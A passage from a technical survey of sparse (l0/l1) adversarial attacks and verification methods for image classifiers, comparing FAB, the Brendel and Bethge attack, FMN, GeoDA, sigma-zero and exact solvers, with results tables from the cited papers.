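The results varied much more for four networks with adversarial training, which the researchers attacked with l1-APGD and SLIDE:

| Network | Tightest cap for l1-APGD | Tightest cap for SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity | none tested | 64/255 |
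| ImageNet, trained against l-infinity | none tested | 4/255 |

On both networks trained only against l-infinity changes, every cap reduced l1-APGD's success rate by more than 5% of its uncapped value. This makes sense because these networks were trained to resist small changes to many coordinates, and a capped attack has to make such changes. The 4/255 for SLIDE on ImageNet is weak evidence to the contrary, because SLIDE succeeded on only 6% of images there even without a cap, compared with 21% for l1-APGD. Success rates were also low on some of the other robust networks, at about 8% to 13% for the two trained against l1 changes, so these results describe only their most vulnerable images.

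### Why clipping afterwards fails

Shirian and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of running an uncapped attack and clipping its perturbation to the cap afterwards. They used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. Enforcing the cap during the search gave a success rate of about 92% for both l1-APGD and FMN, while clipping afterwards gave 46.7% for l1-APGD and 3.8% for FMN. FMN probably lost more because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, so almost any reduction in the perturbation moves the image back across it. Clipping had made l1-DeepFool ineffective in the same way.

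The perturbations that the l1 attacks found depended on large changes, but others within the same l1 budget did not. A test that only clipped finished perturbations would have missed these others and suggested that l1 attacks need large changes. The success of l1 attacks on these ordinarily trained networks therefore does not depend on the one-coordinate solution that the linear model gives without range limits.

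The linear model could still be right. If the boundary is flat and range limits have no effect, an attack with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255 moves the 64 coordinates with the largest weights, and the margin falls by about 4 times their average weight instead of 4 times the largest. The cap makes little difference if those 64 weights are similar, or if the budget is larger than most images need. Spare budget seems to explain part of the result, since halving the budgets required a looser cap in 10 of the 18 combinations, though none needed a cap above 32/255.

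Spreading the change may also make the linear prediction more reliable. Changing four coordinates by 1 each moves the image an l2 distance of 2. Changing 64 coordinates by 16/255 each has about the same l1 norm but moves the image only about 0.5. The bound on the linear prediction's error grows with the square of the l2 distance, so it is about 16 times smaller for the spread-out change.

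## How do later attacks get closer to the smallest change?

DeepFool and SparseFool stop as soon as the class changes, even if a smaller change would be enough. Several later attacks continue from the first success, returning to the boundary repeatedly to look for a point closer to the original image each time. They all use the hyperplane to do this, but in different ways.

### FAB: a pull towards the original image

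Over several steps, DeepFool and SparseFool can drift away from the original image. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein designed for l1, l2 and l-infinity, corrects this. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Linearise the boundary at the current point and pick the rival class whose hyperplane is nearest under the chosen norm.
2. Find the nearest valid point on that hyperplane twice, once from the current point and once from the original image.
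3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly too far to make a crossing more likely.
4. If the class has changed, save the image if it is the closest so far. Then go back a tenth of the way towards the original image and start the next iteration there.

Suppose the original image has two coordinates, a and b, both 0, and the attack has reached (0.3, 0.1). The hyperplane computed there is a + 2b = 0.9. Because b has the larger weight, the smallest l1 change from the current point raises only b, by 0.2, and ends at (0.3, 0.3), which is an l1 distance of 0.6 from the original. The smallest l1 change from the original image also raises only b and ends at (0, 0.45), a distance of 0.45. Both points are on the hyperplane, and so is every weighted average of them.

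Going straight to (0, 0.45) would be risky, because the hyperplane is accurate only near (0.3, 0.1), where the attack computed it. The point (0, 0.45) is an l2 distance of 0.46 away from there, compared with 0.2 for (0.3, 0.3). FAB therefore gives the point reached from the original image a weight of only

α = d_current / (d_current + d_original)

where the two distances run from the current point and from the original image to the hyperplane. It also caps α, at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the example α would be 0.2/0.65, or 0.31, so the cap applies and the attack moves to (0.27, 0.315), plus the overshoot. The total change there is 0.585 instead of 0.6. As the current point approaches the boundary, d_current shrinks and α shrinks with it, which keeps the attack where the hyperplane is accurate.

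Each average gains little, but the attack normally runs for 100 iterations, and whenever it finds an adversarial example, the backward step removes a tenth of the change. Croce and Hein tested the weighted average and the backward step separately under l-infinity, on an MNIST network with adversarial training. The weighted average improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, it still beat a version that did not use the original image to choose its next point.

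FAB ends with a line search between its best image and the original. Suppose the margin is 0.7 at the original and −0.1 at the best image. If the margin changed linearly between them, it would be zero an eighth of the way from the best image to the original. FAB evaluates the network at that point and uses it to replace whichever endpoint is on the same side of the boundary. It does this three times. The printed formula for the point adds the two signed margins where it should subtract them. The attack can also restart from a random point half as far from the original as the best image so far.

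FAB's pull towards the original does not make the perturbation sparse. If an early iteration makes a change to a coordinate that later proves unnecessary, each average and backward step shrinks that change by a fraction but does not bring it to exactly zero. FAB can therefore find a perturbation that has a small l1 norm but still alters many coordinates slightly.

For datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet, Croce and Hein use a variant that needs less computation. It first targets only the class with the second-highest score, then tries the next-highest classes in later restarts. Any change of class still counts as a success.

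### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, so it should not affect an attack. The margin m and its gradient w both become 1,000 times larger, so the hyperplane w · δ = −m contains the same points. The distance to it, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of w, is also unchanged. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the margin, because the margin is a difference between two scores. Everything else in FAB depends only on these points and distances, or on ratios of margins in the line search. Croce and Hein use this to prove that FAB returns the same image for the rescaled classifier.

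PGD on the cross-entropy loss, by contrast, is affected by rescaling the scores. Cross-entropy converts scores into probabilities with exponentials, so when the scores are very large, the probability of the current class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow, which made at least one CIFAR-10 defence look far more robust than it was. DeepFool's step is unaffected by rescaling because it too depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient. Being unaffected by rescaling doesn't help an attack when the gradient points in an uninformative direction.

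### What FAB gains under l1

Croce and Hein tested the l1 version on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using for each dataset a network trained normally, one trained against l-infinity changes and one trained against l2 changes. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images at five l1 budgets per network, for a total of 30 cases. The table gives the averages over all 30 cases, then the averages without the MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes.

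| Attack | All 30 cases | Without that network |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| EAD | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 33.3% | 33.8% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 29.5% | 32.1% |

Most of FAB's lead over EAD comes from one network. Without that network, the gap shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to 0.5, and EAD is the strongest attack in 13 of the remaining 25 cases and FAB in the other 12. FAB's main advantage is that it avoids severe failures. Across all 30 cases, it is at most 1.6 points behind the best attack, while EAD is 58.4 points behind in one case.

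On the network that accounts for the difference, FAB depends heavily on restarts. With an l1 budget of 5, a single run of FAB was slightly weaker than EAD, leaving robust accuracy at 78.3% compared with 76.0%, but 10 restarts lowered it to 39.4% and 100 restarts to 17.6%. Restarts mattered much less on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, where they lowered robust accuracy from 30.7% to 22.4% with a budget of 4, compared with 24.1% under EAD.

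The PGD results on CIFAR-10 are probably too high because Croce and Hein used the SLIDE step and moved 10% of the coordinates at a time. Moving 10% was much worse than moving 1% on the network in the *Mind the Box* table above. EAD is the fairer comparison. SparseFool's results are weak partly because it stops at the first success.

The tests on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, covered 500 images and 15 combinations of network and budget. Average robust accuracy was 71.3% under SparseFool, 40.6% under PGD and 38.1% under FAB, with 5 restarts each for PGD and FAB. FAB was the strongest attack in 12 of the 15 cases. The comparison omits EAD because its implementation was incompatible with the networks.

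These are the running times in seconds for 1,000 images, including restarts:

| Dataset | PGD, 100 restarts | EAD | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,106 | 606 | 161 | 1,613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70,110 | 3,398 | 1,209 | 12,093 |

With 10 restarts, FAB is about three to four times as fast as EAD and about as strong on most networks. With 100 restarts, it takes about three times as long as EAD. PGD is slow partly because it needs a separate run for each of the five budgets. Skipping images the network already misclassifies at a smaller budget would reduce its time. On Restricted ImageNet, FAB took 3,146 seconds on 50 images and PGD took 24,158.

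### Walking along the boundary from the other side

FAB starts at the original image and has to find the boundary, whereas the attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already puts in another class. In the paper's experiments, this is the closest such image in the dataset, which may look nothing like the original. A binary search along the line between the two images finds a point on the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original. It is usually called the Brendel and Bethge attack, after the paper's first and last authors.

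At each point, the attack computes the margin m and its gradient w, and picks the step δ that brings it as close as possible to the original image under the chosen norm. The step must meet three conditions:

- Every coordinate stays in its valid range.
- The step ends on the linearised boundary, so w · δ = −m.
- The l2 length of the step stays below a limit, which defines the trust region.

DeepFool minimises the length of each step, whereas this attack minimises the remaining distance to the original image and only requires each step to be shorter than the limit.

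Suppose the original image is (0, 0), the margin at (a, b) is 1 − 2a − b, and the attack has found the boundary point (0.2, 0.6), which has an l1 size of 0.8. If each step can have an l2 length of at most 0.224, the step along the boundary that most reduces the l1 size is (0.1, −0.2). It leads to (0.3, 0.4), which has an l1 size of 0.7. Two more such steps lead to (0.4, 0.2) and then to (0.5, 0). This last point is the l1 minimum, because the smallest possible l1 size is the margin at the original image, 1, divided by the largest weight, 2.

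The trust region limits how far the attack moves using each hyperplane. Without this limit, the attack would reach (0.5, 0) in one step of length 0.67, which works here because the boundary is flat. If the boundary had a curvature of 1, a step of that length would miss it by about 0.22, whereas a step of 0.224 would miss by about 0.025. After each short step, the attack computes a new hyperplane and corrects the miss, because the condition w · δ = −m brings the attack back to the boundary.

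The limit on step length can make l0 hard to reduce, because l0 does not shrink until a coordinate returns exactly to its original value. In the example, restoring a from the starting point means lowering it by 0.2 and raising b by 0.4 to stay on the boundary, a step of length 0.45. No step of length 0.224 restores either coordinate, so every allowed first step gives the same l0. In general, restoring several coordinates at once takes a step whose squared length is at least the sum of their squared changes. A trust region small enough to keep the hyperplane accurate may therefore be too small to reduce the number of changed pixels.

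Brendel and colleagues found general-purpose solvers too slow and numerically unstable for the problem at each step, so they derived a solver for each norm that makes the attack about as fast per step as PGD. They tested the l0 and l1 versions on five networks with defences, using 1,000 images for each. They report median changes as shares of the input, which the table converts into coordinates and total change. In the table, JSMA is the saliency attack described earlier, and BB is the Brendel and Bethge attack.

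| Network | l0, JSMA | l0, BB | l1, EAD | l1, BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 179 | 56 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 116 | 49 | 18.4 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 65 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 107 | 7 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 80 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

When the attack had to reach a chosen class, the median number of changed coordinates on CIFAR-10 rose from 7 to 9. The researchers tuned the settings of nearly every attack and ran each setting five times per image, so the results reflect favourable conditions.

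The comparison with SparseFool is not convincing. SparseFool's reported median is 100% of the coordinates on all five networks, although Modas and colleagues needed only 2.44% of the pixels on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. A median of exactly 100% on every network suggests failed runs. JSMA is also a weak baseline, so the l0 results show a clear improvement over a 2015 attack but are little evidence of how close the perturbations are to the true minimum.

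The l1 results have better support, because two attacks that approach the boundary from opposite sides found changes of similar size. On Croce and Hein's MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes, which appears to be the same one as in the first row, FAB's successful perturbations had an average l1 size of 3.4. The median for the Brendel and Bethge attack was 3.0. Both attacks found changes several times smaller than EAD did in the second study.

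Starting on the far side of the boundary can also help when the gradient near the original image is uninformative. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* argues that gradients are most likely to be reliable close to the boundary, where the Brendel and Bethge attack spends nearly all of its time. An l-infinity test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) supports this. Three runs of PGD with 250 iterations each reduced an ensemble defence on CIFAR-10 to 7% accuracy, and more iterations did not help. The Brendel and Bethge attack started from heavily altered images and reached 5% in only 20 steps, and a few repeats brought accuracy to 0%. Part of the gain comes from trying a different attack on the few images that PGD had missed.

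The attack seems easy to tune, since making the trust region 100 times larger or smaller than the best setting worsened the results by less than 15%. But Brendel and colleagues measured this only for l2 and l-infinity, and the argument about restoring coordinates suggests that l0 could be more sensitive to this setting.

### FMN: the hyperplane sets only the budget

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021) adapts PGD by changing the budget ε during the attack. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as alternating between a δ-step, which moves the perturbation towards the adversarial region within the current budget, and an ε-step, which adjusts the budget.

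The δ-step is close to ordinary PGD, and the linear distance estimate enters only in the ε-step. Until FMN has found an adversarial example, it sets

ε = (current size of δ) + (margin) / (dual norm of w)

which is just enough to reach the estimated boundary. Suppose the margin under l1 is 0.7 at the start and the largest weight is 1, so the first budget is 0.7. If the attack uses all of it and the margin is still 0.1, with a largest weight of 0.5, the next budget is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

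After the first success, FMN stops using the estimate and instead changes the budget by a small percentage at each step, lowering it if the current image is adversarial and raising it if not. At 5%, for example, a success at 0.9 leads to a budget of 0.855. The percentage shrinks over time, so the budget settles near the smallest size at which the attack succeeds.

An error in the distance estimate therefore has little lasting effect. If the estimate is too small, the attack fails and computes a new one from the point it reached. If the estimate is too large, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary, and later steps shrink it. FMN also doesn't need a misclassified image to start from.

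The distance formula does not apply to l0, because l0 has no dual norm. FMN instead starts with a small number of coordinates and raises or lowers that number by a percentage, and always by at least one. The projection keeps the largest changes and resets the others to zero, much like PGD-l0. The l0 version therefore uses the gradient to decide how to change the coordinates, but does not predict how many it will need to change.

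This projection can keep FMN stuck on the same coordinates, just as it can with PGD-l0. Lowering the budget does not solve this, because it removes the coordinates with the smallest changes, which are not necessarily the least useful.

The two steps are separate, so researchers can change one without redesigning the other. *HO-FMN* tunes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule, but covers only l1, l2 and l-infinity. Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, includes l0 and l1 versions of both FMN and the Brendel and Bethge attack.

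### GeoDA: estimating the hyperplane from labels alone

All of these attacks need the network's gradients. In the label-only setting, an attacker can submit an image and see only its predicted class. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed that the attacker can still estimate the boundary's normal vector when the boundary is nearly flat.

GeoDA first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. It then adds many small random perturbations to that point and queries the classifier for the class of each result. If the boundary is a hyperplane, the perturbations that change the class all lie on one side of it. The average of these perturbations points along the normal, because their components parallel to the hyperplane cancel out. Perturbations that leave the class unchanged lie on the other side, so GeoDA reverses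 their signs and includes them in the average.

Rahmati and colleagues choose a noise size at which about half of the samples change class. The boundary point from the binary search is slightly on the adversarial side, so if the noise is tiny, every sample is misclassified. Every sample is also misclassified if the noise is large, because it degrades the image too much.

For l2, GeoDA moves from the original image in the estimated direction, uses further queries to find where the class changes, and estimates the direction again at that point. With unlimited queries, it converges to the smallest l2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature times the distance to it is below 1. When queries are limited, it works best to use more of them for each new estimate than for the last, about 1.4 times as many with the paper's settings, because errors in early estimates affect the result less.

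### Why labels give a poor sparse attack

The l1 version starts from the boundary point and normal vector that the l2 version found. It ranks the coordinates by |w_i|, pushes the top k to the limits of their ranges, and searches for the smallest k that takes the image past the estimated hyperplane. It does this once, without computing a new hyperplane. A parameter can move the target beyond the boundary, with the same trade-off as SparseFool's λ.

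Rahmati and colleagues tested it on 350 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The table converts the median shares into counts out of the 150,528 coordinates in each image.

| Attack | Queries | Success rate | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 500 | 88.4% | 4.29%, about 6,460 |
| GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.3% | 3.04%, about 4,580 |
| GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.2% | 2.36%, about 3,550 |
| SparseFool (white-box) | n/a | 100% | 0.23%, about 350 |

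Even with 10,000 queries, GeoDA changes about ten times as many coordinates as SparseFool and fails on 9% of images. Increasing the number of queries from 500 to 10,000 reduces the number of changed coordinates by less than half.

The main reason is probably noise in the estimated normal. Suppose the random perturbations have variance 1 in each of the d coordinates. After N queries, the average has a part of length 0.8 along the true normal and a random part of length about √(d/N). With 10,000 queries, the random part has length 3.9, so the estimate is about 78 degrees from the true normal, even if the boundary is exactly flat and all the queries go into one estimate.

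A dense attack still works despite this error, because moving in the estimated direction reaches a flat boundary at about five times the shortest distance. A sparse attack has to identify the coordinates with the largest weights. For a typical coordinate, the useful part of the estimate is about 0.002 and the random error is about 0.01, so only coordinates with weights around five times the typical size stand out from the error.

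Restricting the noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns greatly reduces the number of dimensions, and it cut GeoDA's l2 perturbations by about 27%. This restriction is unlikely to help a sparse attack much, because a normal vector made of smooth patterns cannot isolate a single pixel.

GeoDA also fails on some images where it could have succeeded. Its search for k tests each candidate against the estimated hyperplane instead of the network, so it can accept an image whose class has not changed. The search takes only 18 steps, so querying the network at each step would use a small part of even the 500-query budget, and it would prevent GeoDA from accepting a failed candidate when another one works.

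### Replacing the straight search with a curve

Later label-only attacks kept the estimated normal but relied on it less. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) point out in *CGBA* that a search straight along the estimated normal can miss the boundary if the adversarial region is narrow. Their attack searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. One end of the semicircle is correctly classified and the other is not, so the boundary must cross it. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original image than the current boundary point.

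The semicircular search path comes from the case of a flat boundary. The shortest line from the original image to a hyperplane meets it at a right angle, and every angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the point where the semicircle crosses it is therefore the nearest boundary point in the search plane. This holds even if the estimated normal is wrong, because the estimate only selects the plane. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) traces this idea to GeoDA's hyperplane hypothesis and also estimates the curvature.

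Reza and colleagues tested their attack and GeoDA on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries, the median l2 perturbation was 0.59 for their attack and 2.20 for GeoDA. The original GeoDA paper reported 1.01 for the same number of queries and type of network, so their attack's advantage at large query budgets is uncertain. Two researchers worked on both papers, which makes a simple misuse of GeoDA less likely. At 1,000 queries, the two papers' measurements of GeoDA nearly agree, at 8.4 and 8.2.

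The semicircle relies on right angles, and therefore on l2 distance, and it has no obvious l0 or l1 counterpart. Sparse label-only attacks have mostly used other methods. *RLGPA* (2026) describes Pointwise, which starts with a misclassified image and restores coordinates one by one as long as the image stays misclassified, and SparseEvo, which evolves the set of changed coordinates. Both search over coordinates directly and need no normal vector.

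### A direction, a distance or a destination

The attacks differ in what they take from the hyperplane, and therefore in what happens when it is wrong.

| Attack | What the hyperplane supplies | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | A destination | The next iteration computes a new hyperplane |
| Brendel and Bethge | A destination within the trust region | The step was short, and the next one corrects it |
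| FMN, except l0 | A distance, until the first success | Later successes and failures adjust the budget |
| GeoDA, l2 | A direction | Queries find the real boundary along it |
| GeoDA, l1 | A destination | No correction follows |

When a decision boundary is curved, the safest information to use is a direction, because a line search can find the actual crossing. But a direction is rarely enough for a sparse attack. A search along one coordinate soon reaches the end of that coordinate's range, and the attack must then choose another coordinate and decide how far to move it. A search along several coordinates scales all their changes together, so it cannot identify the unnecessary ones. Sparse attacks therefore need a target point or a way to test sets of coordinates on the network itself.

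## How near do these attacks come to the true minimum?

The size of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on the smallest possible one. Measuring its distance from the true minimum also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size works. Solvers can provide such proofs for small networks. For larger networks, researchers compare many attacks, which identifies the best of them but leaves its distance from the true minimum unknown.

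### Exact answers on small networks

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of active units, so an exact solver searches over these patterns, ruling out many at a time. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), an early solver called Reluplex could take a few hours to check one example on a network with only five input variables and 300 hidden units.

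In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test how close an attack came to the smallest l1 change. Given a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within it or proves that there is none. Suppose an attack has found a change of size 2. If Reluplex rules out size 1, the minimum is between 1 and 2, and the next distance to test is 1.5. The researchers repeated this until the interval was shorter than 0.001.

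Researchers used two copies of a network with three layers of 24 units, one trained normally and one with adversarial training against l-infinity changes. They took ten MNIST digits and tried to turn each into the other nine, which gave 90 runs per network. The l1 runs were slow because the solver needs an extra ReLU unit to compute the absolute value of each pixel's change, which adds 784 units to a network of 72. The attack under test, by Carlini and Wagner, uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the target class.

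| Network | Runs that finished | Average l1 size, attack | Average l1 size, exact | Average improvement per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues consider six runs too few to support a conclusion. On the other network, the attack came close to the minimum. The two average sizes differ by only about 1%, but the average improvement per run is 6.3%, so the attack's relative errors were larger in runs where the minimum was small. The runs that finished also tended to be easy cases. On the normally trained network, the attack's average l1 size was 7.55 over all 90 runs, almost four times its average over the six that finished.

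Under both the l1 and l-infinity metrics, the true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack got stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it. Random first steps did not help much, which is a concern for larger networks, where random restarts are a standard remedy and several attacks could all miss the same solution.

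The experiment did not include a linearised attack, so its percentages do not apply to SparseFool or FAB. It does provide a little evidence about flatness. The number of ReLUs that switched on or off between an image and its adversarial version did not differ significantly between the two networks. Since the adversarially trained network needed larger changes, fewer of its ReLUs switched per unit of distance, which is consistent with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured.

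### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming represents the state of each ReLU unit as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and uses a general-purpose solver to do the search. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found minimum perturbations this way two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, and verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST classifier, it determined whether each test image had an adversarial example under l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. It found one for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none.

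That result does not extend easily to sparse changes. If no pixel can move by more than 0.1, many units cannot switch, and the solver can fix their variables in advance. Under l0, a changed pixel can cross its whole range, so fewer units are certain not to switch. Finding the smallest l1 change is similarly hard because the search starts without a tight limit on the input. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computed the smallest l1 changes that turn an MNIST digit into the network's second choice of class. Even with an improved formulation, only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable.

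### Proving that five pixels are not enough

For l0, recent solvers mostly check whether any change to at most k pixels can alter the class, which is a narrower problem than finding the minimum. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so checking them one by one is infeasible.

One remedy is to check larger sets of pixels that each contain many smaller ones. Suppose an attacker may change two of four pixels. There are six possible pairs, but the three sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} cover them all. If no change within any of these sets alters the class, no change to a pair does either. Larger sets cover more cases but are harder to prove safe. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, a verifier that chooses among possible coverings by predicting the sizes of their sets,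 without constructing each covering first.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines coverings with the exact solution for a flat boundary. Its verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the true margin under any allowed change. The sorting rule from the flat case, applied to whole pixels, gives the lowest value this function can take when k pixels change. If that value is above zero, no allowed change to k pixels can cross the boundary.

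Unlike an attack's linear estimate, this function is never too high, so the proof is valid, but it is often too low for the verifier to decide. When it can't decide, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for instance by requiring that a certain pixel be changed, and computes a tighter bound for each. If it has fixed all k pixels and still cannot decide, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

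Deng and colleagues tested their verifier on 13 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a budget of five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier, an extension of CoVerD, verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

A proof of this kind can show that an attack has found the true minimum. If the verifier rules out every change to five or fewer pixels and an attack succeeds with six, the minimum is six. If the attack needs 20, the minimum could be anything from 6 to 20, and closing that gap means verifying much larger budgets.

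### σ-zero: making the count smooth

In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues took a different route from SparseFool and FAB. Their attack never estimates where the boundary is. It replaces the l0 size with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce:

count(δ) ≈ sum over i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and a change of 0.003 adds 0.01. Any large change therefore adds nearly 1, much as it would under l0. The pull towards zero is strongest on changes of about 0.02, where it is more than a thousand times stronger than on a change of 0.5, whereas an l1 penalty pulls equally on every nonzero change.

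The attack minimises the sum of three terms: the margin if it is positive, a penalty of 1 if the image is still correctly classified, and the smooth count divided by the number of coordinates. The last term never exceeds 1, so a failed attempt never scores better than a successful one. The default version runs 1,000 iterations, each with these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
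2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to its valid range. The first step can move a coordinate by up to 1.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Shorten the next step. Raise τ slightly if the class has changed, to remove more coordinates, and lower it if not.
5. Save the image if it is the sparsest success so far.

The threshold also partly accounts for how much room each coordinate has. In the three-coordinate example, with weights of 5, 4 and 3 and room of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the first step proposes changes of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Clipping reduces these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the threshold then resets the first coordinate, which has the largest weight but hardly any room. SparseFool's solver would have used that coordinate first.

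Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 coordinates. Without the threshold, it changed a median of 3,070 of the 3,072, because the smooth count makes changes tiny without making them exactly zero. When the attack did not divide the gradient by its largest entry, the median was 65. Keeping the threshold fixed at its starting value made almost no difference. Every version kept the smooth count, so the test does not show how much it contributes.

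### How σ-zero compares with earlier attacks

The table gives the median number of coordinates changed in the *σ-zero* experiments. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. C1 is a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity changes, C4 is a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 changes, and I1 is a normally trained ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

| Attack | C1 | C4 | I1 | I1, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
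| SparseFool | 3,072 | 69 | not run | not run |
| EAD | 90 | 768 | 460 | 4.1 |
| FMN | 26 | 34 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Brendel and Bethge, adversarial start | 16 | 22 | 7 | 232 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 20 | 5 | 1.2 |

Every attack except SparseFool succeeded on all inputs. The Brendel and Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero, whose median was 24% lower on average across the networks tested. σ-zero was also about 200 times faster on I1. The Brendel and Bethge attack depends on its starting point. It succeeded on only 15% of inputs on C1 when it used its default start instead of a misclassified image from the dataset.

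SparseFool succeeded on 56% of inputs on C1 and 91% on C4. On C1, it succeeded within 24 coordinates for 18.7% of inputs, but this includes the about 10% of inputs that were already misclassified and needed no change. Raising the limit to 50 coordinates added less than 0.1 percentage points. When Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool on their own adversarially trained network, it never failed and changed a median of only 25 pixels, so the software used in the later test may explain part of the drop in performance.

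### Do the gradients mislead? A check with random search

All the attacks in the table follow gradients, so if the gradients point the wrong way, they could all miss small adversarial perturbations. Sparse-RS, an attack that Croce and colleagues published in 2022, provides a check because it uses only the network's scores. It tries random changes within a fixed budget and keeps those that bring the image closer to misclassification.

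Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 evaluations of the network per image, and the gradient attacks 1,000 evaluations and 1,000 gradient computations. The table shows success rates when an attack may change at most 24 coordinates. M1 and M2 are two adversarially trained MNIST networks, and the Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two versions.

| Network | Sparse-RS | PGD-l0 | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
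|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 79.5% | 74.0% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| M2 | 98.9% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
| C1 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 66.4% | 77.1% |
| C4 | 49.4% | 34.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

M2 is the worrying case because neither PGD-l0 nor Sparse-PGD could break about a third of its images by changing 24 coordinates, yet Sparse-RS, which uses random search, broke almost all of them. Misleading gradients could explain this, although σ-zero also uses gradients and did nearly as well as Sparse-RS. PGD-l0 and Sparse-PGD may instead have become stuck on a poor set of coordinates, as PGD-l0 can when its steps are short.

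On larger images, Sparse-RS, which uses random search, succeeded less often than the gradient-based σ-zero. With 100 coordinates on I1, Sparse-RS succeeded on 89.3% of images and σ-zero on 99.7%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet transformer, the success rates were 45.9% and 78.8%. Gradients are evidently useful on these networks. However, 2,000 evaluations is about the minimum Sparse-RS needs to converge, so a longer run might narrow the gap.

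### AttackBench: measuring against the best of all attacks

For larger networks, where the true minimum is impractical to compute, *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, instead uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. An attack receives an optimality score of 100% if it matches that smallest size on every image.

The score compares areas under curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size. When the network classifies every unaltered image correctly, this is equivalent to comparing average perturbation sizes. Suppose the best known sizes for three images are 2, 4 and 6, and an attack finds 3, 4 and 9. The 9 counts as 6 because sizes are capped at the largest best known size. The averages are 4 for the best known sizes and 4.33 for the attack, so the score is (6 − 4.33) / (6 − 4), or 83%.

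An attack can score high despite large relative errors on some images. If we add a fourth image for which both the attack and the combined result need 60, the average becomes 19 for the attack and 18 for the combined result. The score rises to (60 − 19) / (60 − 18), or 98%, but the attack's results for the first and third images are still 50% too large, so a score of 98% does not mean that perturbations are 2% larger than necessary.

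The benchmark allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting both evaluations and gradient computations. Fixed-budget attacks have to fit a search over budgets into the same allowance. These are the five highest average scores in three of the comparisons:

| Rank | l0, CIFAR-10 | l1, CIFAR-10 | l1, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 93.2% | l1-APGD, 98.0% |
| 2 | FMN, 85.3% | l1-APGD, 90.9% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
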